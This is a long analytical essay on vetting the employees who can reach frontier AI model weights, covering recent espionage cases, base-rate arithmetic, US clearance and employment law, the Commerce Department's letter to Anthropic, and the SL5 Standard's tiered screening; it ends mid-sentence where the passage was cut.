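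Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported in October that a magistrate judge had ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. On 24 November the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond over prosecutors' objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

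On the public facts, none of the SRA's disqualifiers applied to Alfozan when OpenAI hired him. He had been a permanent resident since 2020, Saudi Arabia is not on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, and there is no report of a conviction. There is also no public sign that an intelligence agency suspected him, though such a suspicion would normally be secret. The indictment would have made him a restricted person, because the offence carries up to five years in prison, but it came almost four weeks after OpenAI found the recorder.

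He could not have obtained an ordinary clearance either, but for a different reason. Executive Order 12968 reserves clearances for US citizens, and he was a permanent resident. The rule would also have excluded every other permanent resident at the company.

If he had become a citizen first, the SF-86 would have revealed a good deal about his Saudi ties. The Los Angeles Times found that he was a venture partner at a firm in Riyadh, where a Saudi prince also became a partner at about the same time. He had helped form a group of Saudi professionals to advise companies at home. He also said on a podcast that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had advised him in 2016 to build expertise in America before returning. An adjudicator could well have denied him a clearance under the foreign-influence guideline.

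But these were public facts about a man who talked openly about helping his home country's technology industry, which is legal and common among engineers who work abroad. An intelligence service planting an agent would probably have preferred someone less conspicuous. A refusal in 2025 will look wise if a court eventually finds that he spied for Saudi Arabia, and prejudiced if it finds that he was a tinkerer, but the adjudicator would have had the same file in either case.

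OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. He worked on the product team, and the alleged target was conversation. A vetting scheme limited to people who have access to the weights might not have covered him.

### The Twitter cases

Prosecutors say Saudi Arabia has recruited inside an American technology company before. In 2019 they charged two former Twitter employees with using their access to user accounts to help the kingdom. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, joined Twitter in 2013. Western intelligence officials told the company's executives that he grew close to Saudi intelligence operatives while he worked there. He returned to Saudi Arabia and has not stood trial. The other, Ahmad Abouammo, is an American. According to the complaint, he began looking at user data within a week of meeting a Saudi official in London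 in 2014, and the Saudi government sent him and a relative at least $300,000. The Indian Express' *Former Twitter employees charged with Spying for Saudi Arabia* gives these details.

The Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records that a jury later found Abouammo guilty of acting as a foreign government's agent, among other charges, and acquitted him on five counts of wire fraud. A citizens-only rule would have excluded Alzabarah but not Abouammo. If the complaint is right, neither man had been recruited when Twitter hired him, so even an excellent interview at that point would have found nothing to report.

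### Montes, Teixeira and the limits of a clearance

Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, in 1985. Cuban intelligence had recruited her while she was a graduate student in Washington, and she had secretly visited Cuba. She passed the agency's vetting, became its leading Cuba analyst, and passed a polygraph in 1994. She spied because she opposed American policy in Latin America, and she took almost no money, so a financial check would have revealed little.

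In 1996 a colleague told the agency's security staff that Montes worried him. A security officer interviewed her, found nothing he could act on and kept a note of it. Four years later the officer heard that the FBI was looking for a Cuban agent in Washington and remembered her. Agents arrested her in September 2001, and she later pleaded guilty and received a 25-year sentence. The clearance system had missed her for 16 years before a colleague's unease, combined with evidence from counterintelligence, led to her arrest.

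The Montes case also shows that a list of disqualifiers does little without information about who meets them. The United States had designated Cuba a state sponsor of terrorism in 1982, and the modern SRA bars anyone who acts for the government of such a state. That bar would have legally applied to Montes, but an analyst searching databases in 1985 would have found no record that she was acting for Cuba.

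She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home. Someone could easily steal the insight behind a training method this way, though not terabytes of weights.

Vetting failed at a different stage in Jack Teixeira's case. Teixeira, an airman, posted classified documents to an online chat group, apparently to impress his friends, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Before he enlisted, his high school had suspended him over remarks about weapons and racial threats, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit over the same remarks. Neither fact would have counted in an SRA, because neither was a conviction or any other listed ground for denial.

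The Air Force Inspector General reported in 2023 that the clearance investigation had found possible concerns, but that the adjudicator approved him after weighing the whole person. The inspector general also found that nobody had passed these concerns on to his unit. His supervisors warned him twice in late 2022 about his handling of intelligence, and they might have acted faster if they had known his history. The approval is easier to defend than the failure to inform his supervisors, since many teenagers say alarming things and grow out of it.

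The table compares what each entry check would probably have done with what actually exposed the person.

| Person | SRA | Clearance investigation | What exposed the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivins (never tried) | Pass | Could have refused him, but the Army did not follow up his records | The FBI's investigation after the attacks |
| Ding | Pass | Closed to a non-citizen; thefts still three years away | Google's discovery of the uploads |
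| Alfozan (allegations) | Pass on the public facts | Closed to a non-citizen; many foreign ties to weigh | OpenAI's discovery of the recorder |
| Montes | Barred in law, but with no record to find | Passed | A colleague's report and an FBI lead |
| Teixeira | Pass | Found concerns and approved him | Documents circulating online |

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, which Katherine Herbig wrote for the Defense Department in 2017, is the broadest public study of the subject and offers a better sample than a handful of famous cases. It uses open sources to examine 209 Americans. Most held a clearance when they began spying, although a substantial minority had none. Only a few, such as Montes, are known to have sought their jobs in order to spy. The typical offender decided to spy after passing vetting, sometimes years later and sometimes during a divorce, a money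 problem or a quarrel at work.

This is good evidence that a check at hiring comes too early to catch most spies, but it does not show that clearances are useless. People generally need a clearance to reach secrets worth selling, so most successful spies will have one however good the vetting is. The study also cannot include potential spies whom investigators turned away.

Herbig found that foreign ties had become more common among spies since 1990. That gives the foreign-influence guideline some support, but nobody can say how much without knowing how common such ties are among loyal people with clearances. Her study covers Americans, so it provides little evidence about the foreign nationals whom AI companies employ.

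### Two agents among 2,000 employees

Suppose a company has 2,000 employees with access to its weights, and two of them are foreign agents. Its vetting catches half of all agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal employees. On average, it will flag one of the two agents and about 100 of the 1,998 loyal employees. Each flagged person therefore has roughly a 1 percent chance of being an agent.

The list is so poor because agents are rare. Statisticians call the share of agents in the whole group the base rate, and here it is one in 1,000. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of agents whom the check catches, and *f* the share of loyal people whom it wrongly flags, then

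chance that a flagged person is an agent = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the company's numbers, this is 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.04995), or just under 1 percent. In the next table, the quality of the check changes but the number of agents stays at two.

| Check | Agents flagged, on average | Loyal people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 5% | 1 | 100 | 1 in 101 |
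| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 2 | 100 | 1 in 51 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 1 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| First check, then a second one on everyone flagged that catches 80% and wrongly flags 10% | 0.8 | 10 | About 1 in 13 |

Even a check that never missed an agent would produce a list made up almost entirely of loyal people. Reducing false alarms improves the list much more than catching every agent, and one way to reduce them is to review flagged people a second time. The last row assumes that the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both officials are worried by the same fact, such as an engineer's parents living in Chengdu, the second review adds very little.

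The consequences depend on what the company does with the list. One hundred extra conversations might take an investigator a few months. Dismissing 100 loyal engineers to remove one agent would damage the company and leave the other agent in place. The 1,899 people who passed would be only slightly safer as a group, with one agent among them instead of one in every 1,000.

The SRA is near one end of this trade-off, because it would exclude very few loyal people without a record but would have little chance of catching an agent whom nobody has noticed yet. If its 0.56 percent restriction rate held for the company, it would exclude about 11 people. Judging by the first 72 restrictions, most of them would have felony convictions.

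Clearance adjudicators consider much weaker signs, so they may catch more agents but will also trouble many more loyal people. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 employees, including both agents, have close family in a country that worries adjudicators. Family ties would then be a real warning sign, because each of those 600 people would be more than three times as likely as the average employee to be an agent. But the chance that any one of them was an agent would still be only one in 300, and refusing them all would exclude 598 loyal people. If only one agent had such ties, refusing all 600 would exclude 599 loyal people and miss the other agent.

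### The polygraph calculation

The National Research Council worked through the same problem in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review the Department of Energy requested after a spy scare at its nuclear weapons laboratories. Its committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a polygraph accuracy at the favourable end of what the research could support. Examiners can choose how suspicious a reading must be for someone to fail, so the committee tried two thresholds.

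If examiners set the test to catch 80 percent of the spies, 1,606 people would fail, of whom eight would be spies and 1,598 would be loyal employees. If they set it to spare nearly all the loyal employees, 41 people would fail, of whom 39 would be loyal, and eight of the ten spies would pass. The committee found no setting that solved both problems. It concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees and warned that too much faith in it could harm security.

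Most of the research behind those figures covered tests about a specific event, such as a theft, where the examiner can ask about details. Screening is harder because the examiner does not know whether anything has happened. A trained agent can also practise beating the test. Montes passed hers nine years into her work for Cuba, and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

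The same arithmetic applies to interviews, credit checks and software that scores employees for risk. Researchers have tested the polygraph on people whose guilt or innocence they knew, but nobody has published comparable figures for an SRA or a clearance.

### Why nobody knows the detection rate

Nobody knows how many agents have applied for a clearance or an SRA, because the ones who succeed do not come forward. A study of the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1995 would have counted Montes as correctly approved, and the mistake would have stayed in the data for six years.

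Refusals are just as hard to evaluate. The engineer whom a judge refused in July 2026 because of his parents in China will not receive the access that would show whether the judge was right. A blameless life would not show that the judge was wrong, because China has less reason to threaten the engineer's parents when he has no secrets to give. Governments also keep many counterintelligence successes secret, and an agency that detects a foreign agent may prefer to watch him or feed him false information.

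Even with perfect records, a researcher could not reliably estimate what share of foreign agents the SRA catches, because they are too rare. If one in 1,000 of the people the FBI monitors under the SRA were a foreign agent, which is probably far too high a rate, there would be only about 11 of them.

Parts of the process are easier to test. A company could ask a volunteer to apply under a false identity, or add a hidden second job to a test file, and see whether the investigators notice. This would help show how carefully they work, but not how they would do against an applicant backed by a government's money and forgers, or how well they can predict whom a recruiter will win over four years later.

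### Does vetting deter spies?

Defenders of vetting can reply that much of its value lies in deterrence, which a count of the people it catches leaves out. Suppose four agents would have applied to a company with no vetting, and the prospect of an investigation deterred two of them. The company would still have two agents among 2,000 employees and the same false alarms, but vetting would have halved the number of agents who applied.

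The argument is plausible for some people. An applicant with a false degree or a hidden conviction can easily avoid exposure by applying somewhere else. An employee tempted to sell files may hesitate if he knows that someone will look at his bank records. Vetting can also make a foreign intelligence service's job harder by forcing it to find a candidate with a clean past and a convincing life story.

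Vetting is much weaker against a state that can pick a candidate who will pass. The state may also turn to a contractor with laxer rules, to hacking, or to someone who already has access. In any of these cases, the company might count its vetting as a success and still lose the weights.

The main thing that could deter an insider is the chance of getting caught, and an investigation that ended years ago adds little to that chance. Ding knew enough about Google's monitoring to disguise his uploads, and he went ahead anyway. Montes avoided taking papers out of the building. Neither case shows how many others monitoring discouraged, because people who decide against spying do not appear in court files.

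The National Research Council's committee considered the same argument about the polygraph. It accepted that a test might discourage spies or prompt confessions if people believed it worked, but it found no direct scientific evidence of how much it deters. No one seems to have measured this effect for the SRA or the clearance either. Screening also deters loyal people. A gifted researcher with parents in Shanghai may not apply because she expects to be refused, and counts of false alarms will not include her.

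## Legal limits on vetting a private and partly foreign workforce

An AI company could not order a clearance investigation or an SRA for its staff, even if it were willing to accept all the false alarms. The government runs both, and neither exists to protect private trade secrets. A company that vets people itself has to work within employment law, which mostly deals with ordinary jobs.

### Who can get a clearance

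To get a security clearance, an employee needs a sponsor and a job that involves classified information, and the employer must first have a facility clearance. Under 32 CFR part 117, the rules for contractors that handle classified information, a facility clearance is a finding that the government can trust the company as a whole. A federal agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which must need classified information for government work. It must be a US company with a record of lawful conduct, and it must address any foreign ownership or influence that could put secrets at risk. Its senior manager and the officials in charge of security and countering insider threats must also hold clearances.

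The leading AI companies could probably meet these conditions. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). But the rules let a company request clearances only for employees who need classified information to carry out a contract, not to build up a pool of cleared staff. A company could therefore clear the engineers who install a model on a classified network, but not the larger group training the next model.

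Non-citizens cannot hold a clearance, but some can receive a Limited Access Authorization. They qualify only if they have a rare skill that a specific government contract urgently needs and no suitable US citizen is readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence information, nuclear weapons data and anything the United States would not release to the person's own country. A British researcher might therefore qualify for some material, but a Chinese citizen would qualify for almost nothing. A company that applied RAND's SL5 benchmark literally and required everyone near the weights to be eligible for Sensitive Compartmented Information would have to exclude every non-citizen.

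### When weights become classified

Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. An authorised official must also find that releasing the information could damage national security. Weights that a company trained with its own money on its own data don't meet the first condition, however valuable or dangerous they are.

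Model weights could be classified if the government paid a company to train a model for it or took control of an existing one. They could also be classified if a company trained a model further on classified documents, since the new weights might reveal what the documents contained. In that case, only the new version would be classified, and the original would remain private property.

Congress could go further and restrict weights by law, as the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons. The Act applies even if a private citizen works out the information alone, although lawyers dispute whether the Constitution allows this. Such a law for weights would not depend on a government contract. But if it also applied the clearance rules, much of the workforce would lose access as soon as it took effect.

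### An SRA would need a statute

The SRA suits this workforce better in one respect, because it is open to most foreign nationals with a visa or a green card. But the law that created it covers only select agents, so an AI company cannot have the FBI check its engineers against classified files.

Congress has ordered FBI checks on private workforces before. Operators of nuclear power plants must fingerprint anyone who will have unescorted access and submit the prints for a criminal history check. A comparable law for AI would have to specify which weights it covered, what counted as access, which files the FBI could search, which facts would exclude someone, and how that person could appeal. Defining access would be particularly difficult, since thousands of employees may be able to query a model without being able to copy it.

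Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a more modest bill, S. 5601, in September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, it would cover AI suppliers that have at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts and either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has. These suppliers would have to report how they vet staff and protect weights, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. The Pentagon would learn which suppliers vet people badly, but the bill would not give suppliers access to any government records.

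### How much of the workforce is foreign

No leading AI company publishes the citizenship of its staff. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, said that a significant number of its employees were not US citizens and some were Chinese citizens. She also said only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026).

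Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That category includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the figure doesn't measure the share of non-citizens. Khawam and Schnabel do not explain who counted as "leading". The figure also leaves out most of the engineers, security staff and data centre technicians who might be able to reach the weights.

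They also cite the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. They say it shows that 38 percent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. But the tracker's 2024 edition used papers from NeurIPS 2022, and 38 percent was the share of top researchers *at US institutions* with a first degree from China, up from 27 percent in 2019. Among top researchers worldwide, the share was 47 percent, up from 29 percent.

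The 38 percent figure is more useful because it describes people who work in the United States. But origin in it means the country of a researcher's first degree, and it includes people at universities. It is also based on published papers, so it may miss people at companies that keep their work secret. These studies make it very likely that a citizens-only rule would remove many important researchers from a frontier lab, but they can't show how many. The lab can count them itself, because every new employee has to declare whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or temporarily authorized to work.

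### What an employer may check

A company can question an applicant and call his former employers without government help. If it buys a background report from an outside firm, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies. The company must tell the applicant about the report in a separate document and get his written permission. Before it rejects him because of the report, it must give him a copy. The act relaxes these duties for federal agencies conducting national security investigations, but not for private companies.

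California, where most of the leading labs have their headquarters, has a stricter law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). It covers reports by outside firms on a person's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must describe the nature and scope of the enquiry, obtain written authorisation and offer a copy of the report. Other state and federal laws limit what the employer can ask about or hold against someone.

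| Check | What a private company in California may do |
|---|---|
| Criminal convictions | Ask after a conditional job offer, then weigh the offence against the duties of the job |
| Arrests without a conviction | Generally nothing, unless the case is still awaiting trial |
| Credit report | Obtain one, with notice, for jobs with access to trade secrets |
| Cannabis use outside work | Generally nothing |
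| Foreign contacts and travel | Ask, but not only people of certain origins |
| Polygraph | Not require one |
| FBI fingerprint records and classified files | Nothing without a statute that gives access |

A California AI lab therefore could not copy all of the SRA's disqualifiers, because the one on drugs would conflict with state law. It also could not treat several old arrests as a worrying pattern, although laboratories can do so in suitability assessments where state law allows. A federal mandate would lift some of these limits. For example, California's cannabis rule does not protect applicants for jobs that require a federal background investigation or a clearance.

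The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a lie detector test. A company investigating a specific loss, such as a stolen file, may ask an employee to take one if he had access and it has reasonable grounds to suspect him, but it cannot dismiss him over the result or a refusal alone. Routine polygraph screening would flag many loyal people, so the ban probably does companies little harm.

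### The dispute over showing applicants their reports

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that tries to counter economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that ICRAA can prevent companies from checking applicants for foreign influence. According to Khawam and Schnabel, his reason is that candidates should not see their own counterintelligence assessments. A copy of the assessment could indeed tell a planted spy which contact gave him away, and his intelligence service could avoid that mistake with the next candidate.

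But ICRAA does not forbid the check. It waives advance notice and consent if the employer suspects misconduct, although this seldom helps with a new applicant. An investigation firm can also generally withhold the names of people it interviewed solely for the report. The company could buy only factual information from the firm and have its own security staff assess it, so the applicant would receive the facts but not the assessment. The facts alone might still alert a spy, so the problem Lyons identifies is real, though "prevent" seems too strong.

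Showing people their reports also makes sense because most people flagged in vetting are loyal. A report may confuse an engineer who has a common Chinese name with someone else, and the engineer is the person most likely to notice the mistake.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around the problem. Congress could override the state's disclosure rules for a small set of sensitive AI jobs. Or, under the government's new offer to help with vetting, federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. The second option would protect sources better, but it would also need an appeal process, because an engineer could lose his job over a recommendation that neither he nor his employer could check.

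### Appeals and the Egan decision

Contractors owe their right to a hearing on a clearance partly to William Greene, an engineer who lost his clearance, and then his job, over alleged communist associations. The government relied on informants he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised this procedure. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractors a hearing. Walsh and colleagues point out that procedures still vary by agency.

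Courts are much less willing to question the decision itself. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Thomas Egan had lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal record and past drinking. He asked the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, to decide whether the refusal was justified. The Supreme Court held that the board had no power to decide this. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, that predicting who might reveal secrets calls for expert judgement, and that the responsibility belongs to the executive branch unless Congress decides otherwise.

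After *Egan*, a judge reviewing a clearance denial can generally ask whether the agency followed its own rules, and can hear some constitutional claims, but will not decide whether the applicant is trustworthy. An applicant who fails an SRA has a firmer legal basis for going to court, because the statute provides for judicial review.

Courts can review a private company's decision to dismiss someone who was refused a clearance. Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, lost his job at the defence contractor Raytheon after the government refused him a clearance. He sued for discrimination, saying that the company had kept other engineers who also had no clearance. In 2011 a federal appeals court let the case continue because it could examine Raytheon's decision without reviewing the government's refusal, which it had no power to do.

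An AI company that rejected someone under its own version of SEAD 4 would be in a weaker position than Raytheon, because it would not be acting on a government decision. But the rejected person would have no automatic right to a hearing. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss people without giving a reason, so the person would need to identify a specific law that the company had broken.

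### Citizenship and national origin

After OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan was arrested, some industry figures called for companies to focus on hiring US citizens. According to Infobae, they included Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital. A company that made this a rule for all jobs would probably break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, asylees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. OpenAI probably could not have refused to hire Alfozan just because he held a green card.

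The act makes an exception where a law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract requires citizenship. A company can therefore reserve a job for citizens if the job requires a clearance, but not because of a general fear of espionage. Export law does not usually justify a citizens-only rule, because it treats permanent residents, refugees and asylees the same as citizens. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly using export law as a reason not to hire refugees and asylees. It dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law.

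That protection does not cover people on temporary work visas, but they may have a claim under Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Meta that Section 1981 also protects US citizens when an employer favours visa holders over them. A lab in California could therefore be sued for preferring either group.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from discriminating by national origin, which is not the same as citizenship. A company that sent only its Chinese-born engineers for extra questioning would very likely violate the act, even if all of them were US citizens. The act's national security exception covers only requirements imposed under a federal statute or executive order, not a company's own security programme.

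Asking everyone in the same role about relatives abroad is legally safer than asking only some of them, but Chinese immigrants will still fail the screening more often than other people. If they sued, the company might have to show that the question was necessary for the job. It would have trouble proving this because nobody has measured whether people with relatives in China are more likely to betray their employer.

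### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

The government can exclude foreign employees far more easily than a company can. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. The letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, also covered "deemed" exports. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The licence requirement therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in San Francisco.

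Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as a ban on access by any "foreign national", including employees. The letter itself was narrower because it covered foreign persons, a term that excludes green card holders. A company that confused the two terms could cut off permanent residents when the law did not require it. Anthropic could not separate customers by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers.

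No misconduct by an employee seems to have prompted the order. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. But the order applied equally to Canadian and Chinese engineers. Anthropic could apply for individual licences, but each foreign person would have stayed excluded until the government approved them.

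The law firm Mayer Brown doubts that existing law supports the order. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

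On 26 June, before the dispute ended, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with more than 100 US institutions and their foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

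A nationality rule can take effect within hours because it doesn't require investigating individuals. For the same reason, this one would not have screened out an American such as Ahmad Abouammo, from the Twitter case.

Other companies have reason to expect similar orders. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, until the industry objected. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that Lutnick, in his final letter to Anthropic, reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

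## Designing vetting for people who can reach model weights

To judge people individually rather than by nationality, someone has to collect facts about each employee and decide what those facts mean. The table shows four ways to divide that work between the government and the lab.

| Design | Who collects the facts | Who decides | Non-citizens | New law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records check set by Congress | The FBI, from government files | A federal regulator, mostly by fixed rules | Most can pass | Needed |
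| Government clearances | Federal investigators | Federal adjudicators | Excluded | Needed unless the weights become classified |
| Graduated vetting by the lab | The lab and firms it hires | The lab | Can pass | Not needed, but employment law sets limits |
| Lab vetting with a government check | The lab, and agencies searching their own files | The lab, on the agencies' advice | Can pass | Perhaps needed |

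### A records check set by Congress

Congress could require a check like the SRA for anyone who can reach the weights of the most capable models. At its best, the check would be quick, cheap and fairly even-handed. It would draw on classified files that companies may not see, admit most foreign researchers with lawful status and turn away few loyal people.

Congress could use the SRA as a model without copying its faults. It could drop marijuana use as a ground for disqualification and keep the ground concerning suspected agents of a foreign power. It could also order intelligence agencies to tell the FBI if they began to suspect someone after approval, so that the FBI did not have to wait until the next renewal to find out.

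Even if Congress drafted the law well, its main weakness would be that a records check cannot find an agent like Ana Montes, whom no agency suspected when she applied. A lab might also treat the FBI's approval as proof that an employee was trustworthy and stop making its own inquiries.

### Clearances for a few custodians

If only a few dozen people can copy, move or unlock the weights, the government could give each of these custodians a Top Secret-level investigation. Investigators would question people whom the custodian had not chosen as references, and an official with no stake in the company's launch dates would decide whether to grant the clearance. Continuous vetting would follow. No lab could do all of this alone, which is the best argument for clearances.

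Cleared custodians could also receive classified warnings about attempts to steal the weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, proposes faster clearances for key industry staff for this purpose.

The main weakness of the clearance model is its citizenship rule. The requirement for a government sponsor would be easier to change. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) lets accredited contractors sponsor their own employees for national security vetting. A similar American scheme could let accredited labs sponsor their own custodians, but their foreign engineers would still be ineligible.

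A lab could accept that if its foreign researchers never needed direct access to the weight files. They would run experiments through software that returned results without exposing the weights, and a cleared custodian would handle the files. The protection would then depend on the software as much as on the clearances, because a researcher who got around the software could take the weights without having undergone a clearance investigation.

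### Vetting by the lab, and the nuclear precedent

A lab can start its own vetting scheme now, cover employees of every nationality and adjust the checks as jobs change. It also knows what each person's work requires, so it can tell when someone asks for access they don't need. The scheme's main weakness is that the lab cannot search the government's counterintelligence files. The lab is also judging its own recruits, so a manager who badly wants to hire an engineer may pressure the security staff.

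Federal rules can strengthen vetting by an employer, as they do at nuclear power plants. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 73.56, the plant's operator decides whether each person who wants unescorted access is trustworthy and reliable. The operator verifies applicants' identity and work history, looks into their credit and reputation, reviews their FBI criminal records and arranges psychological assessments. Once people have access, their colleagues must watch for worrying behaviour, and they must report their own arrests. The operator repeats parts of the investigation at least every five years. Someone who loses access can ask for a review by a manager who had no part in the decision.

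A similar rule for AI would give labs access to FBI criminal records that they cannot now obtain. It would also apply to every lab, so companies that vet carefully would not lose recruits to those that don't. Nevo cites the nuclear regulator as a precedent for exceptions to employment law and wants two federal agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and DCSA, to design the screening. But the nuclear rule mainly guards against sabotage, and a criminal record check would not reveal that an intelligence agency suspected someone of spying.

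### The SL5 Standard's five sensitivity levels

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a much more detailed plan for vetting by the lab in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, which wants labs to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The task force is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that acknowledges on its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the best current practice at AI companies falls short of that level. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The March 2026 text is a preliminary draft.

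The lab assigns each position a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access the position gives to the most sensitive models and the systems that protect them. It reviews these levels every year. Higher levels add obligations to those of the lower levels.

| Level | Screening | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) and SenL-2 | "Private SF-86" and basic checks | Confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
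| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 and deeper checks | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86; interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel; acceptance of the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Private SF-86; interviews with the employee and references | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

The "Private SF-86" is a long disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire, and the lab checks the answers against sources that a private company can lawfully use. Everyone fills it in, including people with only ordinary corporate access. This could be a mistake, because the lab would collect private details about its entire workforce, similar to those hackers stole from OPM, even though many employees could do little harm to the weights.

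Monitoring also becomes stricter at higher levels. At SenL-1 and SenL-2 it consists of periodic criminal checks and audits of the employee's accounts, while SenL-5 custodians accept intensive monitoring of what they do on the most restricted systems. The lab can suspend an employee's access if warning signs appear.

The lab rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1, shortening to every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a higher level or whose conduct triggers a warning. Either interval would have required at least one new check in the 19 months between Linwei Ding's first upload and Google's discovery. Ding could still have lied about his companies, but he would have had to lie on a form that specifically asked about them.

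The two-person rule applies to important operations on the weights and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian for any operation on the weights. The lab can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a key so that neither person can unlock the files alone. An agent would then have to recruit a colleague, trick one, or find one who approves requests without reading them.

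Two people must also be present in a "Red Zone", a shielded area containing the protected network. Only SenL-5 employees may enter without an escort, so even a SenL-4 engineer must be escorted the whole time. Because the draft puts every access point to the research network inside a Red Zone, a researcher who worked there every day would need either a custodian's clearance or a full-time escort. The highest level could therefore include many more people than its description suggests.

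Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they doubt that it is enough. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. A lab's interviewer has little chance of detecting a false life story made with those resources. Thiergart and colleagues therefore consider two-person authorisation particularly important.

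The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, in an unofficial copy of the standard's June 2026 edition, gives two options for vetting people with unescorted access to the areas that hold the weights. The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates. The task force says this would provide the strongest assurance but might require a new law. The second is the SenL scheme, which labs can run alone, though it would benefit greatly from government information. *Open Questions*, in the same edition, leaves open whether private vetting can be sufficient and how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. The lack of an answer on non-citizens is a serious gap for a partly foreign workforce.

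Timing is another difficulty. The task force wants a lab to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Top Secret investigations recently averaged 82 days, and a disputed clearance can take years. A lab that chose the government path would therefore have to vet its future custodians well before it needed them.

### Adapting technology control plans

Khawam and Schnabel would build vetting into technology control plans, which companies already use to comply with export law. A plan sets out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used these plans for decades to employ foreign staff. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

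An aircraft manufacturer can log who opened a stored design, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was not in any file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want AI labs to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

They would match the depth of vetting to the damage a person could do:

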